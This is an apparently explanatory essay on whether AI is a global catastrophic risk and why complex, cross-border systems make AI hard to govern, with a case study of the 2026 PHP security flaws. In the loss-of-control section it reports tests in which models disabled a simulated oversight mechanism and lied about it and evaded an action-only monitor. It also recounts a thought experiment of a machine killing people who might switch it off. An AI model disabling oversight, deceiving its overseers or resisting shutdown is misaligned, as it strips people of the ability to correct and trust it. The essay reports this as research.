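# AI and the Failure of Global Governance: Catastrophic Risk, Complexity and the Role of Law

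## What does it mean to say that global governance could fail because of AI?

Global governance is the set of treaties, institutions, standards and informal arrangements that states and others use to manage problems that cross borders. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of those problems. A few countries build the most advanced AI systems, but the systems affect every country, and most of the law that applies to them is national. Global governance could fail because international institutions do not manage to control AI, or because AI weakens the institutions, including those that deal with pandemics, war and the climate. People who study catastrophic risk have worried about both possibilities for more than a decade, mostly separately.

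### The basic terms

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, warns against confusing global governance with global government. Nobody runs the world the way a government runs a country. Global governance is what states, international organisations and others do to manage world affairs, whether well or badly.

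Asteroid defence is a small example of global governance that works. After recommendations at the United Nations (UN) in 2013, space agencies and observatories set up a network to share observations and a group to plan missions that could deflect an asteroid. Sundaram and Mani (2025) describe the first real alarm in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid whose chance of hitting the Earth exceeded 1%, the agreed threshold for action. The network informed governments and organised more observations, which had ruled out a collision by April 2025.

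A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, but definitions of the threshold vary widely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. The Global Challenges Foundation put it at a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people, and Luke Kemp and colleagues have since proposed a quarter. Sundaram and Mani, who collect these definitions, regard the figures as fairly arbitrary, but the choice affects which events count. Covid-19, with 7 million deaths by one count and up to 20 million by another, may pass the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. Even the influenza of 1918, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the people then alive. Below, the term broadly covers events that affect tens of millions of people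 or in which trillions of dollars are lost. A threshold that counts only deaths would leave out a financial collapse that ruined whole economies but killed few people directly.

An existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A plague on the scale of the Black Death would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one like an asteroid strike that wiped out the species.

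Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in 2023 but no longer is.

Lawyers also distinguish hard law, which binds the states that accept it, from soft law, such as declarations and voluntary standards, which does not. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both in the same emergency. Its International Health Regulations are binding and oblige member states to notify the WHO of outbreaks that may threaten other countries. Once the WHO's director-general has declared an international emergency, the organisation issues temporary recommendations, which states are free to ignore. No body enforces even the binding regulations, however, and by one assessment that Sundaram and Mani quote, many countries applied them only in part during Covid-19 or deliberately disregarded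 them.

### Two ways to fail

Global governance fails when its arrangements do not prevent or limit a harm they exist to manage, or when the arrangements themselves stop working. The claim that AI could cause the first kind of failure needs different evidence from the claim that it could cause the second.

One claim is that institutions will fail to control AI. In this scenario, an AI system does grave harm across borders because no international arrangement had the authority to prevent it, or because nobody with authority knew in time. The institutions themselves may remain intact. Judging this claim means looking for gaps in what they are allowed and able to do.

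The other claim is that AI will weaken the institutions, for instance by making it harder for governments to agree on the facts. AI could then do harm without directly causing a catastrophe, because the institutions could no longer do as much about other dangers. Evidence for this claim would be that institutions are functioning worse than they used to.

Failing to control AI can cause institutions to break down. Suppose a company releases a model that can produce convincing official documents in any language, and no international body has the power to examine it or ask for changes. A year later, an unfamiliar disease appears in two neighbouring states. Someone who stands to gain from confusion uses the model to forge thousands of laboratory reports and ministry memos, then circulates them. The WHO depends heavily on what governments tell it, and the governments no longer know which figures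 to believe, so the director-general declares an emergency late. By then, several states have shut their borders and are ignoring the WHO's non-binding recommendations. Two of them, convinced that the WHO hid the truth, stop funding it. This leaves a weaker institution to deal with the next outbreak or dangerous model.

The forgeries in this story are hypothetical, and whether AI could damage trust this much is an open empirical question. The later steps have a precedent in Covid-19, when, according to Sundaram and Mani, national and local governments managed the crisis with very little coordination between states.

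### Two entries on one list

Lists of catastrophic risks have usually treated AI and failing governance as separate risks. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A Safe Governance Space for Humanity*, list both "collapse of international governance" and unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended). In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list of twelve risks, Pamlin and Armstrong classed AI as an "emerging" risk, alongside synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and gave "Future Bad Global Governance" its own category.

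They used "bad governance" to mean more than the breakdown of institutions. It also included failing to solve major problems that have a solution, such as absolute poverty, and making things worse, for example by constructing a worldwide totalitarian state. They still considered a collapse of the world system the most direct way for a governance disaster to kill large numbers of people.

The separation was also incomplete. Pamlin and Armstrong held that bad governance could aggravate each of the other eleven risks and that each of the eleven could aggravate bad governance, which implies that AI could worsen governance and bad governance could worsen the risk from AI. They also doubted that either the makers of an extremely intelligent AI or an international regime could easily control it. Both claims about AI and governance had therefore been published by 2015, but in very general terms.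 Saying that all eleven risks could worsen governance explains little about AI in particular. They described the effects of bad governance as direct only for climate change, nuclear war and the collapse of global economic and social systems.

More usefully, Pamlin and Armstrong observe that most measures against a catastrophe are themselves decisions of some government or international body. Efforts to guard against bad governance therefore have to come from the institutions that are failing, which they admit makes such efforts "tricky". This is a fair reason to treat governance failure as a risk in its own right, as well as a contributor to all the others.

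The Global Challenges Foundation nevertheless dropped the entry on bad governance. Its *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) has chapters on ten risks, including AI, but none on bad governance.

### Who governs catastrophic risks?

Rhodes and Kemp, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, then examined how well the world governs each hazard on the Foundation's 2018 list. Earlier studies had looked at the UN or at international law in broad outline. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reprints their survey, which other authors cite as Kemp and Rhodes (2020) and which describes the world in 2019.

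They covered eight hazards: AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, super-volcanoes, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), unknown risks, and a combined group of pandemics with biological and chemical warfare. They added inequality and ecological collapse as conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. For most of these items they mapped the "regime complex", all the institutions that deal with the same international issue, and noted what the arrangements cover, where the gaps are and what needs attention. The maps include treaties and also expert networks where those do most of the governing, as with volcanoes.

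Some of the hazards, such as climate change and nuclear weapons, are covered by major treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp judged that the institutions mostly lacked clear means of enforcement and had not solved the underlying problem, which is that each state gains by leaving the effort to others. Resources also varied widely between similar treaties. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and inspected facilities, while the convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no system for verifying that members comply.

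Rhodes and Kemp also found in their survey that even well-developed arrangements tended not to cover the worst cases. They identified no dedicated mechanism in the climate treaties for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point, and little provision anywhere for the aftermath of a large nuclear war. The UN's disaster office concentrated on natural hazards that were less than catastrophic.

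For AI, the problem was that international bodies lacked mandates. Rhodes and Kemp identified three uses that could be catastrophic: cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, and a system with roughly human-level general abilities that is misaligned or misused. For cyberwarfare, they found an agreement among six states and a non-binding manual supported only by members of NATO, the Western military alliance. An existing weapons convention could have covered autonomous weapons, but the great powers showed little interest. No international law directly governed the development of human-level AI. The UN's telecommunications agency held annual AI summits but could regulate only telecommunications, and the International Organization for Standardization had a committee on AI standards but no mandate over the catastrophic uses. Companies and researchers only partly filled the gap. A 2017 count that Rhodes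 and Kemp cite found 45 projects working towards human-level AI, of which 15 were directly involved in safety research.

Overall, they concluded that governance is fragmented. Institutions' memberships and mandates do not match, whether they deal with the same hazard or different ones. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or the job of foreseeing them. Attempts to make the UN think further ahead had achieved little. For example, a proposal for an ombudsman for future generations failed at the Rio+20 conference in 2012.

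The survey is the widest of its kind, and its findings about who has or lacks a mandate are easy to check. Its judgements of effectiveness are less rigorous, since Rhodes and Kemp describe each map as representative and do not measure outcomes on a common scale. Fragmentation also does not by itself prove failure. Rhodes and Kemp count the treaties that protect the ozone layer as effective, although these belong to a very fragmented field of environmental law. They also see drawbacks to adding institutions: the existing ones are short of money, poorer states struggle to attend every forum, and more bodies mean more rules that contradict each other. The survey is good evidence that institutions were not equipped to control AI in 2019. It offers almost no evidence on whether AI weakens institutions, because it assesses governance and does not treat it as one of the hazards.

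### What has changed since

Some of the gaps have narrowed. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which requires national disaster planning to take such risks into account. Negotiators finished the text of a pandemic agreement in April 2025 after more than three years. The European Union adopted binding rules on AI in 2024, though these are regional law. In 2025, Sundaram and Mani still called the governance of catastrophic risks fragmented and singled out AI as a notable gap. Their assessment is not fully independent, since they work at the same Cambridge centre and draw on the earlier survey.

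The UN has also made a start on foresight. For its *UN Global Risk Report* (2024), published in July 2025, it asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks. The report again lists AI separately from the collapse of multilateral institutions, through which many states act together. Respondents ranked AI 17th in importance and institutional collapse 27th. They put AI among the risks for which institutions were poorly prepared, particularly at identifying the danger, and thought institutions were comparatively well prepared for their own collapse. These opinions date from 2024, and the survey gives nobody the power to act on them.

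The confidence in institutions may already look dated. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) describes a "growing vacuum" as multilateral institutions weaken, and treats economic confrontation between states as both a cause and a result of that weakening. AI need not be a cause of this decline, but any international effort to govern AI now begins with weaker institutions than those Rhodes and Kemp described.

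AI has worldwide effects, but law is mostly national. The central question is whether this mismatch is itself a global catastrophic risk. The answer depends on why complex, connected systems are so hard to regulate and how AI is affecting the institutions that are supposed to govern it. A further, practical question is what national law, international law, liability and new treaties can and cannot do about the mismatch.

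## Should AI be treated as a global catastrophic risk?

A danger can be a global catastrophic risk without being likely. The asteroid network issues a warning once the chance of an impact passes 1%, so most of the asteroids it warns about will miss. Nobody has agreed on such a figure for AI, and there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate one. The argument for treating AI as a global catastrophic risk rests on three premises: AI could cause harm on a catastrophic scale, the harm would cross borders, and no single actor can prevent it. If all three are true, national law cannot manage the risk alone.

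### Could the harm be catastrophic?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the most thorough review of the evidence. Governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. It covers research published before December 2025 and recommends no policies. The dangers it describes that are most likely to reach a catastrophic scale are biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

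General-purpose AI models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, even after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much material barriers still hinder such novices. The 1918 influenza showed that a pathogen can kill tens of millions of people, but it is uncertain how much AI adds to the danger.

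The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. But defenders can use the same tools, and Bengio and colleagues do not know which side will gain more. To count as a global catastrophe, an attack would have to disable something like electricity or payments in many countries for a long time, and none has come close.

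Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. This would require a system that can undermine control, tends to do so, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computing or a power grid. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 could not do such things reliably enough, or for long enough, to escape control. Experts disagree about whether later systems will.

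That conclusion is already a year old. The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The researchers had told the models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), so the result is stronger evidence that models can evade such a monitor than that they tend to.

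Much of the case for the first premise is that catastrophic harm from AI cannot be ruled out. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, told UN News that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause such harm (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Global Issues, 2026). This supports the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it gives no probability. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so its warnings are not fully independent confirmation of the safety report's.

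### Would it cross borders, and could anyone prevent it alone?

AI models spread across borders, as pathogens and malicious software do. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learnt, so that anyone can run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Most other models run as online services. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models. A fault in one leading model can therefore reach users in most countries at once.

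Many harms from AI stay local. A chatbot's bad medical advice injures one patient, and a country where few people use AI will see little effect on its jobs. The second premise would therefore be false as a claim about all AI harm, but it holds for the kinds that could become catastrophic, and the argument depends only on those.

The third premise depends partly on competition. Bengio and colleagues write that companies face pressure to spend less on safeguards when they expect a lasting advantage from moving early. A cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, told UN News that no country can deal with the technology alone.

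The premise that no single actor can prevent an AI catastrophe is only partly true for the United States. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 15% for China, according to estimates quoted by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. With authority over that much of the industry, the US government could prevent much of the risk by itself. But it could not prevent a catastrophe that began with a Chinese model, just as nobody else could prevent one that began with an American model. The premise holds if it means that no actor can remove the whole risk.

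### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

People often imagine an AI catastrophe as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine with the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

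Kasirzadeh sets out an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken societies until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers already study these disruptions as social or ethical risks of AI, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. The forged outbreak reports imagined earlier would be another example. The triggering event, which need not involve AI, is a shock that a healthy society would have survived but that spreads from one weakened system to the next.

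Both hypotheses are about existential risk, but the same distinction applies to lesser catastrophes. Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual and does not specify where the critical threshold lies. This makes the accumulative hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any bad trend could count as a step towards collapse. The hypothesis also requires that damage build up faster than societies repair it. Banks and election officials adapt to new kinds of fraud, but there is little evidence yet on whether they will keep adapting fast enough.

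The two kinds of catastrophe call for different laws. The law has to prevent a sudden one, because compensation is of little use when the damage exceeds everything the responsible company owns. Nuclear regulation is a useful model. An operator has to satisfy a regulator that a reactor is safe before starting it, and the regulator can order a shutdown. For AI, this approach would mean tests before release, limits on what a system may control, and stricter duties above a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes seriously dangerous. These rules can focus on the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

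There is no such moment to intervene when harm accumulates. Every AI product may pass its tests while the combined effect gets worse, much as every car in a city can meet its emission limit while the air becomes unfit to breathe. Somebody has to measure the combined effect over years and have the power to tighten the rules as it grows. Many of the relevant rules belong to competition, employment, privacy and election law rather than AI law, and they apply to the many thousands of organisations that use AI as well as to the few that build it. Licensing every frontier model could therefore still leave a country unprepared for this kind of catastrophe. Lawsuits are more useful here, because the separate harms are small enough for a court to deal with, although no defendant pays for the general weakening of society.

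### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, and they may change their own answers.

They recruited participants by email, through professional networks, by asking experts to suggest colleagues, and through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited by email or at a colleague's suggestion, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance or risk. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

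Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

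They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify those efforts.

Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These four were among the five with the highest expected severity:

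| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Two more risks stayed above 10% with mitigation: environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

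Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17% for governance failure and competitive dynamics under business as usual. They define governance failure as rules and oversight not keeping up with AI. The sense used here is broader and includes institutions that break down for other reasons. One expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 40% explained that poor governance causes racing and unsafe deployment, which then cause the damage. Saeri and colleagues add that competitive pressure gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. Developers and governments, which the experts held chiefly responsible for dealing with the risks, could therefore become less reliable at the same time.

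Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages are averages of opinion. They are good evidence that many people who work on AI risk, after reading each other's reasons, do not consider a catastrophe by 2030 a remote possibility. The experts also expected less harm from every risk when they imagined countermeasures. But each expert may have imagined different ones, so the study cannot show which measures would work.

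Whether AI counts as a global catastrophic risk depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. A threshold of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses is far below the level of a global catastrophe, which affects tens of millions of people or causes trillions of dollars in losses. One participant objected that a million software engineers who each lost a year's salary of 100,000 dollars would meet the lower threshold, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Forecasting tournaments have used much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, and their probability estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%.

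The choice of respondents may also explain some of that gap. Specialists often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than forecasters with a good record do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the respondents whose region was known, 79% came from Europe or North America.

The percentages also do not add up to a total risk. If competition led a company to release a dangerous model, and somebody used it in a cyberattack, that catastrophe could count under three headings, or four with governance failure. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6%) overlap. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion would follow if the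 figure were a well-tested probability. An average of opinions is too weak to support it, but is still a good reason to study the risk more closely.

### Objections to the catastrophe frame

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, hospitals and ministries will take years to hand important work over to AI, leaving time to notice and correct mistakes.

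This is a good argument against some scenarios of sudden catastrophe but a much weaker one against misuse, because someone who wants to make a pathogen does not have to wait for organisations to change. Regulators are organisations too, and if they change slowly they may waste the extra time. Still, the two sides agree on a fair amount of policy. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint article with authors who expect far more rapid change, supports keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers more transparent, and having independent auditors check them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected defence, and it is the obvious defence against an accumulating catastrophe.

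Others object to the way people talk about the risk. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Members of the UN panel criticised such rhetoric later that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Google DeepMind builds frontier models and so has an interest in the matter. Ressa complained that people have long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant. Morris (2026), in *VET*, similarly argues that exaggerating AI's promise or its danger makes it harder for the public to understand the technology.

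In the remarks reported, no panel member denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their own report had warned in July that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and Ressa had spoken that month of an "information Armageddon". Their criticism does apply to confident predictions that give a date. If a prediction of extinction by 2030 fails, it will be easier to dismiss a sound warning about biological weapons. At the same event, Bengio asked for a clear distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate. Anyone who calls AI a global catastrophic risk can make that distinction by stating the threshold they have in mind and the evidence for each step.

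A more political worry is that treating AI as a catastrophic risk concentrates power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that companies use the prospect of artificial general intelligence to attract investment. This gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", since if one company does not build it, another supposedly will. If people believe AI is unstoppable, warnings of catastrophe may persuade them that it is too dangerous for most people to handle and should be left to a few large companies or the security services. Governments that take emergency powers are also slow to give them up.

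Concern about future disasters may also distract from the people AI harms now. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, distinguished his own worries from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The safety report shows this shift in attention. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, partly because the UN panel was going to cover the wider ones.

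However, the experts in the Delphi study regarded the concentration of power as a possible catastrophe in its own right. When Saeri and colleagues asked all of them for their three greatest concerns, they named only weapons and cyberattacks more often. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, reducing present harms would also help prevent a later collapse. But these points answer the critics only if the resulting law addresses both problems. A licensing system that kept test results secret and that only the richest companies could afford would prove the critics right. Independent auditors, published evaluations and time limits on emergency powers would help, but they would slow decisions and might reveal details that an attacker could use.

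## Why does complexity make AI hard to govern?

A regulator can test an AI model before its release, but much of the danger may arise later, when thousands of organisations connect the model to their own systems and to one another's. Ecologists, economists and physicists have long studied such networks, which they call complex adaptive systems. These systems have many parts that adjust to one another, so nobody can predict how the whole will behave from its parts.

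### Complex and complicated problems

City traffic has all the main properties of a complex system. Connectivity means that a blocked junction delays drivers who never go near it. Feedback occurs when drivers hear of the jam, turn into side streets and block those too. Some patterns emerge only from the whole, such as a jam that drifts backwards along a motorway although every car in it moves forwards. Control is distributed, because thousands of drivers choose their own routes. Small changes can have large effects. One driver who brakes too hard can start a jam on a crowded road, though not on an empty one.

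A complex system differs from a complicated one. Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), in *Governing Complexity*, use a jet engine as their example of a complicated system. It has many parts, but the relationships between them are fixed. An expert can take the engine apart, learn what each piece does and predict how the whole will run. Rules for engines can follow the same method. A manufacturer tests the components and then the engine, an inspector certifies the design, and the results hold for every engine built to it.

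Rules of this kind work badly on complex problems. Tests of single components miss the interactions between them, which grow in number faster than the components do. For example, 100 connected systems form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. Accident investigators learn less, because the same cause may have a different effect next time. There may be no central authority who can carry out an order. The parts of the system also react to the rule. A company, for example, might change its behaviour when an inspector arrives.

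Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that the founders of the post-war international institutions designed them for complicated problems. The design worked where states could isolate a problem reasonably well, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It works much less well for climate breakdown, because energy, farming, trade and the atmosphere interact to produce it.

Most real problems have both complicated and complex parts. During Covid-19, developing and distributing a vaccine was largely a complicated problem, but the effects of the virus spread far beyond public health systems. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Kreienkamp and Pegram class nuclear war as less complex than climate breakdown, however severe it would be, because a limited number of people make the key decisions. AI partly resembles each. A regulator can inspect the few companies that train frontier models, but many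 organisations use those models and their systems affect one another, which makes that use much more complex to govern.

### Complexity in AI

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI systems, the way developers train them and the settings in which people use them all have the properties of complex systems. They discuss nonlinear growth, unpredictable emergence, feedback loops, cascades and tail risks (rare events with extreme consequences).

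Growth is the easiest to measure. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year, on average, between 2010 and 2024. More recently, according to the UN panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that rate holds for the two years a law may take to draft and pass, AI will be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the time the law passes. But steady exponential growth is predictable, so it alone would not make AI complex.

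Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which practical abilities will emerge. A recent example involves PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In 2024 its developers noticed a potentially dangerous memory fault but found no way for an attacker to exploit it. Security researchers using AI found one in August 2026, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language.

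Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. Some of the suddenness may come from how people measure ability. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in only 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99%, 90%. Smooth progress on the steps therefore looks like a leap on the task. This explanation makes the comparison with freezing water doubtful, but it does not help regulators much, because a cyberattack also succeeds only when every step does.

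Feedback loops arise when the output of an AI system changes the data or the people that the system later depends on. If an algorithm predicts house prices and sellers follow its predictions, those predictions partly determine the prices it learns from next. Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, which in some circumstances makes them worse, though developers have used such text successfully to train reasoning models. In a newer loop, in software security, AI-assisted researchers now send the PHP security team far more reports than before, and the team uses AI to help sort them. More than 100 of the reports the team worked through after 1 July 2026 were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A person still makes every decision, which limits the loop but leaves a few overworked experts as the bottleneck.

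In a cascade, each failure causes further failures. For instance, a power cut can take down the internet, and losing the internet can cause more power cuts. For AI, Kolt and colleagues worry most about foundation models, general models that companies use to build many products, because a small defect in the model can reappear in all of them. They also imagine an AI system that controls the water supply of a region whose data centres need that water for cooling. A fault in the system could shut down the data centres, including those that run AI systems elsewhere. This is a tail risk, and there is no example of it yet.

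Some of this complexity is hard to fit into legal definitions. Systemic risk usually means the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and disables the whole. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for certain risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Kolt and colleagues object that the Act's definition largely ignores unpredictable, cascading effects because it refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" ones. This criticism is only partly fair, because the definition also refers to effects that can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

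### How far a cascade spreads

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 5 when R is 0.8, and 20 when R is 0.95. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.65 adds less than one failure, but raising it by the same amount from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 15. Adding a few connections between systems can therefore do little harm for years and later do a great deal, even though the new connections look like the earlier ones.

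If R is above 1, the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail, though it can also die out early by chance. If the number of further failures each failure causes varies randomly around the average (in a Poisson distribution), a cascade with R at 1.2 will die out about 69% of the time. Chance can also make a system with R below 1 look safer than it is. With R at 0.95, about 39% of initial failures trigger no others, so a regulator who had seen only two or three incidents could easily think the system was robust.

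The formula also affects what the law should aim at. If a sector has ten initial failures a year and R is 0.95, it will have 200 failures in all. Safety rules that halve the initial failures reduce the total to 100. Rules that lower R to 0.8 reduce it to 50, without making any single product more reliable. An operator can lower R by keeping a manual backup, requiring a person's approval before one system acts on another's output, or making it possible to disconnect a faulty system quickly.

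The formula simplifies real cascades, in which R changes as people respond and some parts have many more connections than others. Kolt and colleagues give no estimate of R for AI, so the formula explains why connections matter but not how close any real system is to the dangerous range.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Systems that depend on the same thing can also fail together, even when failures don't spread between them. Suppose that 100 operators, such as hospitals and power companies, each rely on an AI model that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. They could each have their own model, with the models failing independently, or they could all use the same one.

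| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of operators that fail in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten years without any failure | about 1 in 23,000 | 90% |

The chance that all 100 independent models fail together is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With a shared model, these two events are the same, so each has a probability of 1%.

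The more dangerous arrangement therefore has fewer recorded incidents. A regulator who waits for incidents will spend ten years investigating the independent models and will probably see nothing wrong with the shared one. If the 100 operators are also spread over 50 countries, each national regulator might supervise only two of them and never learn that the other 98 use the same model.

Real systems fall between the two columns. Operators with different models may still share a cloud provider, and operators with the same model may use it so differently that a fault harms only some of them. A single supplier may also be better at safety than 100 small ones. But even if it reduced the chance of failure to 0.1%, all 100 operators would still be far more likely to fail simultaneously than if they used independent models.

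### The PHP flaws of October 2026

So many websites depend on PHP that its recent problems are a reasonable test of these ideas, even though it is not an AI system. The memory fault from 2024 was one of two related flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could then run code on the server without logging in. The other flaw was in PHP's error-recovery code, which nearly every request uses.

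The repair took two years, for reasons typical of complex systems. Any fix risked breaking older programs, creating new ways to crash a site, or requiring changes to many extensions written by outsiders, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" caused by that process and a lack of resources. Then, on 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the fault, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

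The foundation and its partners planned to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, they wanted to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. This was informal global governance, with no treaty and no authority that could compel anyone. The plan nearly worked, but on 20 October the official reference numbers of the flaws began to circulate online, and PHP published the fixes the next day, earlier than planned. One company, Chainguard, had shipped fixes to its customers before the agreed time. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports do not withstand scrutiny.

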